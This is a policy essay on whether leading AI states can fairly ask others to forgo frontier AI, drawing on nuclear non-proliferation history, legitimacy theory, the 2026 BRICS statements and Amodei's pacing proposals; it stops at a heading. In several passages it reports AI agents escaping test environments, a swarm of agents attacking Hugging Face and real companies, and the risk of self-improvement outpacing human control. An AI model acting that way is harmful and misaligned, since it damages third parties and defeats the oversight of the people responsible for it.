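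A rule is determinate if it makes clear what it requires. A 1958 convention let states claim the seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that as far as they could exploit its resources, so the boundary moved with technology. The 1982 Law of the Sea convention replaced this with distances and measurements. A compute limit would be measurable like the 1982 rule, whereas a ban on "dangerous" models would leave the boundary unclear, as the 1958 rule did. The NPT combines a determinate ban on acquiring weapons with an indeterminate duty to negotiate on disarmament.

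Symbolic validation is the use of signs, rituals and tradition to show that a rule has authority. UN peacekeepers are lightly armed and could not defend themselves in a renewed war, yet much stronger armies often hold back when they see UN emblems. A rule's age also gives it authority, which helps to explain why governments defend the old rules on diplomatic immunity so firmly. A new AI agency would begin without established symbols or a long history.

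Coherence requires a rule to treat like cases alike and to base any exceptions on a general principle. Franck imagines a plan that forgives the debts of countries whose names begin with the letters A to M, which nobody would accept. By contrast, the members of GATT, the postwar trade agreement, let rich countries give special access to goods from poorer ones. This broke the agreement's rule of equal treatment but served its purpose of increasing trade for all. An exemption for the countries leading in AI would have to pass the same test. The fact that a country developed frontier AI first does not by itself explain how letting it keep the technology would make anyone safer.

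Finally, a rule has adherence when it is connected to accepted rules for making and interpreting rules. A treaty negotiated through recognised procedures has more adherence than an informal deal between a few governments.

For Franck, fairness consists of legitimacy and distributive justice (a fair division of benefits and burdens), and the two can conflict.

Buchanan and Keohane object that Franck does not distinguish clearly enough between normative and sociological legitimacy. The objection is strong. Franck's four properties help explain why a rule attracts compliance, but a clear, old and consistent rule can still be wrong, and Franck himself notes that even unjust rules strongly attract compliance once they are old. His account is therefore a better guide to whether states would keep an AI bargain than to whether they should.

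### The view that state consent is enough

An older and simpler view is that a rule binds a state if and only if the state agreed to it. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the law binding states comes from their own free will. On this view the NPT legitimately binds the states that joined it, but not India, which never did. A signature is also easy to verify, unlike most of Buchanan and Keohane's conditions.

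Few scholars now think that all international law rests on consent. Lister (2011), in *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law*, accepts that peremptory norms bind states without their consent. These are the few fundamental rules, such as the ban on genocide, that no treaty can override. He argues that actual consent is still an appropriate basis for much of the remaining law.

Franck points out that the duty to keep agreements cannot itself come from an agreement, because a state would need a prior duty to keep that agreement. He concludes that some obligations come with membership of the community of states. Consent is therefore not the only source of obligation, but it does not follow that other states may impose a new and burdensome obligation, such as giving up frontier AI, on a state that never agreed to it.

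Buchanan and Keohane raise the more damaging objection that a dictatorship with no right to rule its own people has no legitimacy to pass on to a treaty by signing it. Even a democracy's signature proves little if staying out would be ruinous, as it would be for a small country outside the WTO. In *Consenting is not willing*, the international lawyer Alain Pellet similarly distinguishes consenting to a rule from wanting it, since a state may consent because it has no real choice.

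They also deny that every state must consent, since that would give tyrannies a veto. Defenders of the veto usually reply that it protects weak states from strong ones, but they think weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than within them. That is plausible for an institution that restrains powerful states, but it gives weak states no reassurance about a bargain that restrains only them.

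### The asker, the procedure and the terms

Hurd notes that belief in a rule's legitimacy can come from its source, the procedure that produced it or its substance. A request to forgo AI can fail on any one of these independently of the others. The asker may lack standing, meaning the moral position to make the demand. The negotiators may have used an unfair procedure, or the terms may be bad. Three invented cases show why it helps to distinguish these failures.

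Suppose a leading state asks all others not to publish the weights of models that could help someone design a pathogen, while its own companies go on publishing them. The terms are sound, but the state is being hypocritical. Other states still have a good reason not to publish, because a pathogen would be just as deadly whoever made the request. But the leading state loses any claim to deference, so when it is unclear whether a particular model is dangerous enough to withhold, the others have no reason to accept its judgement over their own. A different state could make the same request without this problem.

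In another case, a chip supplier threatens to cut off a small state unless it signs an agreement under which both accept the same limits and inspections and get the same access to models. On Buchanan and Keohane's view, the signature does little to make the agreement legitimate, because the small state did not give it freely. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes would have disagreed, since he thought that a promise to obey a threatening power created authority as legitimate as any other. Even if Buchanan and Keohane are right, the small state may still have reason to comply. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz 2016) argues that institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if nobody agreed to them under free and fair conditions. But if the small state later asked to renegotiate, the supplier could not fairly accuse it of breaking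 its word.

Sixty states could permanently give up frontier training in exchange for five years of discounted access to one company's models. Suppose they did so without pressure, and their parliaments approved the treaty after open debate. If consent is enough, the treaty is legitimate. Franck could accept that the process was right and still call the result unfair. Buchanan and Keohane would ask whether the states go on consenting and whether they can revise the terms once the discount ends. There is a real risk that states will be left without the benefit they bargained for, as happened with Article V of the NPT. Free consent does much to justify the treaty, but it justifies it less as the years pass and the treaty binds governments that never chose it.

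### Five questions for an AI bargain

Together, these accounts suggest five questions to ask of any proposed bargain.

| Question | Accounts that support it |
|---|---|
| Can anyone justify the inequality between leaders and asked states? | Franck: exceptions need a general principle, and states are equal in law |
| Does the asker have standing and credibility? | Hurd: belief in a rule can depend on its source; Buchanan and Keohane: conduct must match professed goals |
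| Do the leaders bind themselves? | Franck: clear duties are harder to evade; Buchanan and Keohane: integrity |
| Do the parties share checks and benefits fairly? | Franck: distributive justice; Buchanan and Keohane: comparative benefit and open information |
| Can the asked states refuse? | The consent view; Buchanan and Keohane and Pellet: a signature is not always a free choice |

The consent view directly supports only the question about refusal, since it treats almost any terms as acceptable once a state has freely signed. The question about standing has the weakest support. Franck judges rules, and Buchanan and Keohane judge institutions, so neither account deals directly with a government that proposes a rule before any institution exists. Applying Buchanan and Keohane's integrity test to such a government is a reasonable extension of their argument, because a state asked to forgo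 the capability has to decide whether to trust the leaders before it can see how a new agency behaves.

The table omits Buchanan and Keohane's test of minimal moral acceptability, which excludes arrangements that violate basic human rights. Few people propose an AI treaty that would fail this test, so it does little to distinguish the serious proposals.

### Whether a large enough danger is sufficient

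Some people would say that all these questions are secondary to preventing a catastrophe. If one published model could let a small group kill millions, a single state that refused to cooperate could defeat everyone else's precautions, and requiring its consent would give it a veto over other people's survival. Guzman's *Case Against Consent* argues more generally that international law relies too heavily on consent, and that states cannot solve the world's greatest problems unless they overcome this obstacle.

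Raz's theory of authority strengthens the case. He held that a directive normally has authority over someone if following it helps them do what they already had reason to do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Every government already has reason to protect its people from catastrophe. If a government would do this better by following a common rule than by relying on its own judgement, the rule could have authority over that government even if it never signed it.

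Buchanan and Keohane also allow for emergencies. An institution that fails one or two of their three tests may still be legitimate if no feasible alternative exists, the outcome without it would be bad enough, and there is reason to believe it has the means and will to correct its faults. The institution's benefit must also be great enough to excuse the particular fault. Protecting basic rights might excuse a lack of integrity, but making trade somewhat freer could not excuse human rights abuses.

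On the other side, the philosopher Bernard Williams accepted that a state must provide security to be legitimate, but argued that it must also justify how it does so. Likewise, a great danger from AI is a reason to restrict the technology, but it does not show that the leading states should keep what the others give up. If anything, it is a reason to restrict the leaders, because they would usually have the most dangerous models. Miotti's proposal avoids this difficulty by including the leaders, whereas a bargain modeled on the NPT needs a separate argument for exempting them.

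It also matters who declares the emergency. Companies in the leading states build the most capable models and know most about them, and those states' governments could gain from keeping rivals behind. A warning from the leading states might be sincere and correct, but a state asked to forgo the capability cannot tell unless outsiders can examine the evidence. Buchanan and Keohane's demand for open information therefore matters most in an emergency, when governments are most tempted to drop it.

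The argument from danger can justify acting before every state has agreed, since negotiations may take years and a published model cannot be recalled. It is a much weaker defence of lopsided terms, because the leading states could usually accept the same restrictions without adding to the danger. It also weakens with time. A temporary ban on releasing a certain kind of model could be legitimate without everyone's consent if it also bound the leaders and independent experts had checked the evidence for it. If the leaders then made the ban permanent and exempted themselves, they could no longer claim that there had been no time to negotiate.

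## The objection that some may have what others may not

After India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, much of the world condemned it. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, replied that autumn in *Foreign Affairs*. His essay, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998), argued that the NPT arbitrarily divides nuclear haves from have-nots and that India could not accept such a regime. It is the classic statement of the argument from unequal treatment, which holds that a rule is unfair if it lets some states keep what it forbids to others.

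### Singh's argument

Singh was defending a policy, not writing a formal proof, but his reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. All states' security interests are equal and legitimate.
2. Nuclear weapons make the states that have them more secure, as the five nuclear-weapon states confirm by keeping theirs.
3. Nothing about the five explains why the weapons would work for them and not for others.
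4. The division is permanent, because in 1995 the parties extended the NPT indefinitely and unconditionally.
5. Other states therefore have no reason to accept the division. Either everyone should disarm or everyone should have equal security.

Singh expresses the third premise by asking why deterrence would not work in India if it works in the West. There is no answer in the treaty, because its cut-off date is not the kind of general principle that Franck requires for an exception.

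Singh's first premise is hard to deny, but it isn't enough to establish his conclusion. People can have an equal right to safety without an equal right to every means of protecting themselves, which is why most countries let the police carry weapons that they forbid to others. The comparison only partly supports the five nuclear-weapon states because, unlike the police, who answer to the public, they answer to nobody for their arsenals.

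If the division is unfair, India has a complaint against the five, but that alone does not justify building weapons. Pakistan tested its own devices within weeks, so India's tests brought neither disarmament nor equal security for everyone. A critic in the magazine Himal Southasian rejected the "nuclear apartheid" defence and argued that India was already more secure militarily than it had been a decade earlier. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* traces the tests to a consensus that the weapons were essential to security and to a public desire for international recognition. Singh's argument could still be right, but these other motives suggest that the treaty's unfairness does not fully explain India's decision.

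### Security from other states' restraint

Defenders of the NPT reply that the second premise covers only what a weapon does for its owner. A state that renounces nuclear weapons gets some assurance that its neighbours have done the same. If its neighbours would have responded to its weapons by building their own, the state may be safer when no one in the region has them. Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals with sensitive nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities, and both later joined the treaty.

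The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), finds that most states still consider a non-proliferation regime to be in their national interest, though many resent how it works. One would expect this if states gain from each other's restraint.

India gained much less. The treaty allowed China to keep its nuclear weapons, while Pakistan had stayed outside the treaty and, Singh writes, received Chinese help. He describes India as the only country "sandwiched between two nuclear weapons powers". He adds that an ally's nuclear guarantee protects many non-nuclear states, leaving only Africa and southern Asia unprotected. He exaggerates, since Indonesia, for example, also lacks a guarantee. But Tannenwald also lists unequal access to this protection among the main grievances against the treaty.

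This reply therefore works for most states but not for India. It also does not justify exempting the five, because their neighbours would gain from their restraint too.

### The promise that the inequality would end

Tannenwald accepts that international rules can place unequal demands on states if the difference has a principled basis. In the NPT, that basis was the promise of disarmament, which meant the inequality was supposed to be temporary. She writes that the end of this inequality may be distant but "cannot be nonexistent".

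The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which the parties had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Singh's view that this legitimised the five arsenals for ever overstates what they agreed, because the same conference adopted a document that, according to Tannenwald, specified for the first time that the goal was to eliminate nuclear weapons and not just to negotiate. But the non-nuclear states did lose a future date on which they could threaten to let the treaty lapse.

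The conduct of the five has since made the promise harder to believe. The United States and Russia have cut their arsenals far below their Cold War peaks, but all five have modernised their forces, and Britain and France signed a fifty-year pact to cooperate on maintaining their stockpiles. Egypt's ambassador to the UN said that countries in the Middle East felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". States accepted the inequality as temporary, so it becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts.

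### Waltz's case for more nuclear states

A third reply is that each additional nuclear state adds another arsenal that someone could steal from, mishandle or use in a panic, whether or not the five keep their promises. On this view, the world can have good reason to stop a tenth state from getting the bomb even if the first nine never deserved theirs. Graham and Shaw (1998) report that the belief that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security contributed to the 1995 extension. Thomas Graham led the American effort to secure that extension, so he knew the negotiations well but was not a neutral observer.

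Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of international relations, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons could make the world more peaceful. In his view, the weapons make it so obvious how destructive a major war would be that even hostile leaders become cautious. He thought a small arsenal was enough to deter an attacker who could not be sure of destroying all of it. He saw no good reason to expect new nuclear states to be more reckless than the old ones.

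The political scientist Scott Sagan answered that military organisations, not perfectly rational leaders, look after the weapons. Such organisations follow rigid routines, hide their mistakes and may favour attacking a rival before its arsenal is ready. In 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Waltz's supporters point out that the war stayed limited, while Sagan's supporters point out that nuclear weapons did not prevent it.

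If Waltz was right, the treaty can't be justified on safety grounds and Singh's objection succeeds. If Sagan was right, there is good reason to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. But his evidence came largely from accidents and near misses in the American arsenal, so the danger he described is also a reason for the existing nuclear states to disarm.

### Grievances in states that want no bomb

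Some critics doubt that this objection affects what governments do. In the New Paradigms Forum's *Haves and Have-Nots*, the former American official Christopher Ford found it curious that people discuss nuclear weapons in terms of fairness but rarely do so for other unequally held technologies. Conservative critics generally hold that states base their decisions about nuclear weapons on security and use unfairness as an excuse.

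Tannenwald answers that governments with no interest in nuclear weapons make the same complaints. South Korea, an American ally, wanted to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, both of which can also produce weapons material. The United States resisted, although it accepted both activities in Japan, and South Korean leaders found the difference deeply unfair. The United Arab Emirates agreed to give up enrichment permanently in return for American nuclear cooperation, and some officials wanted to make that the standard for new agreements. At least eighteen countries already enriched uranium, so many others saw this as a second renunciation, on top of giving up nuclear weapons.

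She finds that unfairness has damaged the treaty mostly by making states unwilling to do more. Non-nuclear states that support the treaty have resisted stronger inspections and tighter withdrawal rules because the new burdens would fall mainly on them. She concedes that security and economic interests also play a part, and that the treaty has survived decades of complaint. Her evidence shows that unfairness makes the regime harder to strengthen, but not that it has driven members out.

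### The 2008 waiver for India

The clearest test came in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, changed its rules for India. The group was largely a response to India's first nuclear test in 1974. Its members had a rule against civil nuclear trade with states that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India did not accept such safeguards, and as a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT it had no prospect of doing so.

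In 2005 President George W. Bush offered India nuclear trade if it separated its civil facilities from its military ones and put the civil ones under safeguards. The United States wanted closer strategic ties and a larger market for its nuclear industry. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India an exception that let it import reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and building more.

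The head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, supported the deal because it placed more of India's facilities under inspection. Indian leaders thought it also corrected an old injustice.

But the exception was for India alone and set no criterion that other countries could meet. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. It then announced that it would block talks in the Conference on Disarmament on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons. The Conference decides by consensus, so Pakistan could stop the talks alone. Its delegate objected to the "discriminatory waiver", which he said would widen the gap between India's and Pakistan's stocks of material.

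Only one of the two complaints in that statement is about fairness. Pakistan had a smaller stockpile than India and might have opposed the talks even without the waiver, but the waiver gave it a public justification that other governments found hard to dismiss. Tannenwald also raises a more general problem, that states that had joined the NPT saw a state that had refused to join keep its weapons and still receive the civil trade that membership was supposed to bring.

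### One rule for all in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires every party, without exception, to renounce chemical weapons, destroy any it has and accept the same inspections. India, which had refused to join the NPT for three decades, joined the convention at the start. It declared a stockpile it had previously denied having, and by 2009 it had destroyed all of it under international supervision. Singh cites India's membership as proof that it will accept bans that apply to everyone.

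India's choice fits his argument well, but it has another explanation. Chemical weapons mattered much less to India's security than the nuclear option did, and the great powers could give them up because they had more effective weapons. The convention shows that an equal ban is possible when the strongest states are willing to lose the capability, but it cannot make them willing.

Equal rules under the Chemical Weapons Convention have not guaranteed equal compliance. The United States finished destroying its stockpile only in 2023, more than ten years after the final deadline. International investigators found that Syrian forces used chemical weapons after Syria joined the treaty. A group of mostly Western supplier countries also kept separate export controls on chemicals, which some developing countries call discriminatory.

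The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose and quantity, so ordinary chemical industry can continue under inspection in every country. This approach is a useful precedent for AI, which also has many peaceful uses. An AI agreement could easily copy the convention's equal obligations, but it would have more trouble with the test of purpose and quantity, because the same model can repair software or attack it.

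### The same argument for frontier AI

Singh's reasoning needs some changes before it applies to AI:

1. All states have equal claims to security and to economic development.
2. Frontier AI contributes to both, as the leaders confirm by investing in it and guarding their lead.
3. The leaders have no better claim to these benefits than other states. They only developed the technology earlier.
4. A bargain that exempted the leaders would keep the asked states behind, and further behind as the leaders' models improved.
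5. The asked states therefore have no reason to accept it unless the leaders accept the same limits or make up the loss.

The objection is stronger for frontier AI than for nuclear weapons, because forgoing AI could also hold back a country's development. A country can have a modern economy without nuclear weapons, but without frontier AI it might lose productivity in every industry.

The second premise is easier to attack than it was in Singh's version. A company can gain a lot from an AI model that someone else trained, and many useful applications do not need the newest model, so a state that gave up only the training of frontier models might lose little growth.

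The replies to Singh also change when applied to AI. Mutual restraint would still protect a state from neighbours armed with an automated hacking system, but that protection would not make up for any growth the state gave up. A promise that the inequality is temporary would be easier to write into an AI agreement, which could expire or let new states qualify, as Belfield's does. That promise might be worth less, though, if a few years' lead in AI became a lasting advantage.

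The argument that more holders mean more danger is strong for published weights, and Waltz's dissent, which rests on deterrence, does little to weaken it. Deterrence requires an attacker who expects the victim to identify him and strike back. A criminal group with a downloaded model may never be identified and has no cities to strike. But this is a reason to stop developers in every country from publishing such a model.

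### BRICS and the demand for access

The closest thing to a collective answer from the states asked to forgo frontier AI came from BRICS, a group of eleven countries that includes Brazil, India, South Africa and Indonesia. On 12 September 2026 its leaders adopted a declaration in New Delhi that called AI an "immense opportunity" for growth and sustainable development. Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) reports that they asked for better access to AI resources along with safety and reliability, and for cooperation towards a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem". The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) adds that they linked AI to power grids, manufacturing and financial security.

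Amodei published his pacing proposal on the same weekend. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* reports that he wanted any global slowdown to protect the lead of the United States and its allies. A government in New Delhi or Brasília could read that as a leading developer stating the fourth premise.

BRICS also includes China, a leader in AI, so it does not speak only for states asked to forgo frontier AI. In *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II*, China's president, Xi (2026), said that all countries must write international rules and that the rules should apply without double standards. He offered to lead a BRICS community for open-source AI. A day earlier, in *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session I*, he had attacked the policy of "small yard, high fences", a phrase American officials coined for strict controls on a narrow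 range of technology.

These are Singh's themes, but China also benefits when other countries build on Chinese models. ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) notes that the joint declaration omitted China's plan, and infers that India and the United Arab Emirates, among others, had not fully embraced China's vision.

In *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth*, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, expressed more concern about the danger than the declaration did. He urged the summit to listen to developers who warn about cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that people may struggle to control. He agreed with Amodei that AI companies need to be subject to outside audits and government authority, and he proposed an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. According to Xinhua's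 *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026), he also wanted mandatory reporting of serious incidents and "simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies.

The word "simultaneous" is important because it rules out restraint now in exchange for help later. iAfrica's *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI* takes Ramaphosa to mean that developing countries should not have to accept governance of technologies they have no means to build. It also notes that South Africa had no AI policy of its own, having withdrawn its draft in April after readers found invented academic citations in it.

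### Dependence on foreign AI

Much of the commentary from Africa and South Asia is more about dependence than about being denied the most powerful models. In South Africa's Mail & Guardian, the columnist Imran Khalid writes that only 32 countries host advanced, specialised data centres, and that Africa and Latin America together control less than 3 per cent of the world's computing capacity. He compares this imbalance to colonial trade, in which poorer countries supply raw data and buy back finished software. He is as wary of Chinese standards as of Western ones, because he expects each side to write rules that protect its own industries.

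Khalid calls training general-purpose language models from scratch a losing proposition for states short of capital. He recommends shared regional data centres and specialised tools for farming, water and public health instead. A ban on frontier training would not affect that plan, but restrictions on chips or open-weight models could ruin it.

Indian and other scientists make a similar complaint. The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) warned that the concentration of AI capability in a few countries and firms was deepening the digital divide. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, an essay in TIME, Aditya Vashistha (2026) also argues that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments control it, an objection that better access to models would not resolve.

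These positions leave room for some limits. In February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration at the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, which listed trustworthy AI alongside "democratizing AI resources". No government at either summit had yet received a formal request to forgo frontier AI, so their statements there show their priorities but not how they would vote on a treaty.

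### The danger to the asked states

Supporters of a non-proliferation bargain can reply that uncontrolled AI also threatens the states being asked to forgo frontier systems. A pathogen designed in one country could spread to others. Hospitals and banks in poorer countries run much of the same software as those in rich ones, often with fewer people to repair it, so a widely available hacking tool might harm them more. Ramaphosa's speech suggests that at least one of the states being asked finds this argument convincing.

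The reply gives states that are asked to forgo frontier AI their own reason to prohibit the publication of dangerous model weights, report incidents and regulate any developer on their territory. It also answers anyone who uses Singh's argument to claim a right to the same dangerous system that a leading state has, because a second uncontrolled system would not protect a country from the first.

The case for non-proliferation does not justify exempting the leading states from limits. The models that escaped their test environments and attacked real companies in 2026 came from American developers, not from countries that want more data centres. If a model built in a leading state can harm people in Kenya or Bangladesh, their governments have a claim to know how dangerous it is and to ask for limits on it.

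A better defence of unequal possession is that someone may need the most capable models to find software flaws before attackers do. That could justify letting a few supervised developers keep what others forgo, much as one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia keep the last declared stocks of smallpox virus. But this justification would hold only while those developers used the models to protect everyone. It would not entitle them to sell the same models for profit while denying other countries the chance to compete.

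The danger from a small number of models also does not justify restrictions on ordinary computing. A farmer in Malawi would lose nothing from a limit on the release of a model that can design a pathogen. But if the same agreement kept his government from buying chips for weather forecasts and crop advice, its drafters would have to show that those chips were dangerous too.

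## Whether leading developers and their governments can credibly ask

Proposals to limit frontier AI tend to come from the companies and governments that lead its development. Other governments can question the proposer's standing to make the demand, or its credibility, meaning whether it will keep its own side of the bargain. A hypocritical proposer may still be credible if a court would punish it for breaking its word. Even a sincere company may lack credibility, because its next owners might not share its views.

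### Cohen on who may condemn

The philosopher G. A. Cohen examined the standing to condemn others in *Casting the First Stone* (2006). His example was an Israeli ambassador who had condemned Palestinian terrorism on British radio. Cohen asked whether the ambassador was in a position to condemn it, leaving aside whether terrorism can ever be justified. He described two replies that can silence a critic without showing that the act was right. One is "you too", meaning the critic has done something similar or worse. The other is that the critic shares responsibility for the act, for instance by leaving the other side few alternatives.

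Governments could make both replies to the leaders in AI. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a June 2026 report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to carry out offensive cyber operations. If the report is right, another government could ask why it should forgo a capability that Anthropic helps the US government use. As for shared responsibility, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote in a post translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race", since other companies would build the models anyway. American developers justify their own speed similarly, by pointing to China.

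Later philosophers disagree about why hypocrisy matters. R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that a hypocrite treats her own interests as deserving more protection from blame than other people's, which denies that people are moral equals. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller added in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018) that the right to blame rests on this equality, so a person who applies a rule unequally without justification loses the right to blame others for breaking it. Macalester Bell had argued in 2013 that hypocrites keep this right, because their criticism can still inform people and improve their conduct.

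A demand can be correct even when the state making it is a hypocrite, like the invented state that told others to withhold model weights while its own companies published theirs. Ori Herstein argues in *Understanding Standing* (2017) that when a speaker lacks standing, the listener may disregard the demand itself as a reason to act, but the other reasons remain. So even if a government rejects Anthropic's right to lecture it, it still has to find out whether the danger is real.

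Cohen wrote about condemnation, which is harsher than a request. A smoker who begs a teenager never to start is not a hypocrite if she admits that her own smoking is a mistake. The leading developers cannot easily use this defence, because they do not regard building frontier AI as a mistake. They need to show a relevant difference between themselves and the states they ask to forgo it.

### Costly signals and promises that stop paying

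Governments' promises are hard to believe because they are easy to make and governments cannot see each other's intentions. *Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, describes one way round this problem. Employers cannot observe an applicant's ability directly, but an able person can earn a degree with less effort. If a degree takes so much effort that a less able person would not bother, employers can treat it as evidence of ability. Similarly, an act reveals a party's intentions only if an insincere party would not have found it worthwhile. Expense alone is not enough, since an insincere company would also delay a product if the delay won it favourable laws.

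The political scientist James Fearon applied this reasoning to governments in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader can sink costs, which she bears whatever she does later, as when she mobilises troops. She can also tie her hands by creating costs that she would bear only if she backed down, as when she makes a public commitment that voters would punish her for breaking. A company that delays training a model sinks a cost, while a law that fined it for training too early would tie its hands. A sunk cost is some evidence of the company's current intentions, but it does not stop the company changing its mind, because the cost cannot be recovered either way.

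Even a sincere promise is weak if breaking it later will pay, which is known as the commitment problem. In a simple model, a party keeps its promise only if

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *G* is the gain from breaking the promise, *L* is the loss if others find out and *p* is the chance that they do. Suppose a developer could gain $10 billion by secretly resuming a paused training run and would lose $30 billion if caught. With a one in four chance of being caught, its expected loss is $7.5 billion, so cheating pays. Monitoring that raises the chance to one in two doubles the expected loss to $15 billion and makes the promise credible. But if the finished model becomes worth $20 billion, cheating pays again. Because AI models are becoming more valuable quickly, a promise that is credible this year may not be credible next year.

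Shifts in power make promises between states less credible. Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use that strength to demand better terms. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. A state that gave up frontier training while the leaders' models kept improving would have to trust a promise from parties that needed its cooperation less each year.

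### What Amodei proposed in September and November 2026

Two essays by Anthropic's chief executive show these problems. They propose both a shared slowdown and denying supplies to China, so a leading developer is asking for restraint while trying to stay ahead. They do not ask states to renounce frontier AI by treaty.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

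He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever others did.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law stands in the way.
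- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* recounts how he ranked possible agreements for the global step by difficulty. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest, followed by testing models before release, then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and finally a full slowdown or pause. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

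In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, and to act against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's). He wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He had supported chip controls long before he called for a slowdown.

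In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, along with a speed limit on self-improvement and rules for pacing the frontier as a whole. The testing rules would let the government block models it judged unsafe, and the speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and still wanted to keep the export controls.

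Amodei's reason for treating China differently is at least a general principle of the kind Franck asks for. Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), argues that repression has always needed human enforcers and that frontier AI could remove this limit. It cites China's use of facial recognition and other surveillance in Xinjiang. This principle is a better answer to the "you too" objection than having developed the technology first, although elections do not guarantee that a government will use AI well. But it covers only authoritarian states, so it gives India, Brazil or South Africa no reason to forgo something that American companies keep.

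### Beijing's objections

China's foreign ministry replied two days after the September essay. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. The essay and White House policy differ on chip sales, since Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips.

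*Targeting China's AI*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, made the fullest case against Amodei. It accused him of planning to cut off China's supply first, widen the gap and only then negotiate a slowdown, and called the plan "hypocritical and short-sighted". It added that China was too large a part of the world's AI industry to exclude, and that trying to would make a loss of control more likely. The commentary gives little credit to the limits Amodei wanted for American companies, including his own, but its description of the strategy is close to accurate. Anthropic's May paper aimed for a lead of 12 to 24 months and said that safety talks with China would go best if America had a large advantage.

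Other Chinese critics questioned Amodei's motives and consistency. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. That is a reason to check Anthropic's claims, but it is not evidence that they are wrong. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at once. Rivals have done both before. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used joint export controls to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union, and Washington still signed arms control treaties with Moscow.

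But those treaties were signed when the two sides had roughly equal nuclear strength, and each could expect the other to go on needing the agreement. Amodei's plan would have China slow down while chip controls made it relatively weaker. If the American lead grew to two years, Washington would lose less by abandoning the agreement and China would be less able to respond. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like for Beijing if Washington was also restricting China's access to chips. The September essay's missile analogy leaves her question open, because Amodei wants to preserve an American lead rather than the kind of balance the missile treaties preserved.

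The objection is weaker for the easier agreements on his list. China would gain from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons even if it trusted nothing else the United States said, since a pathogen could kill people in China too. A speed limit on self-improvement needs much more trust, because a government that secretly ignored it could pull far ahead.

### The American replies

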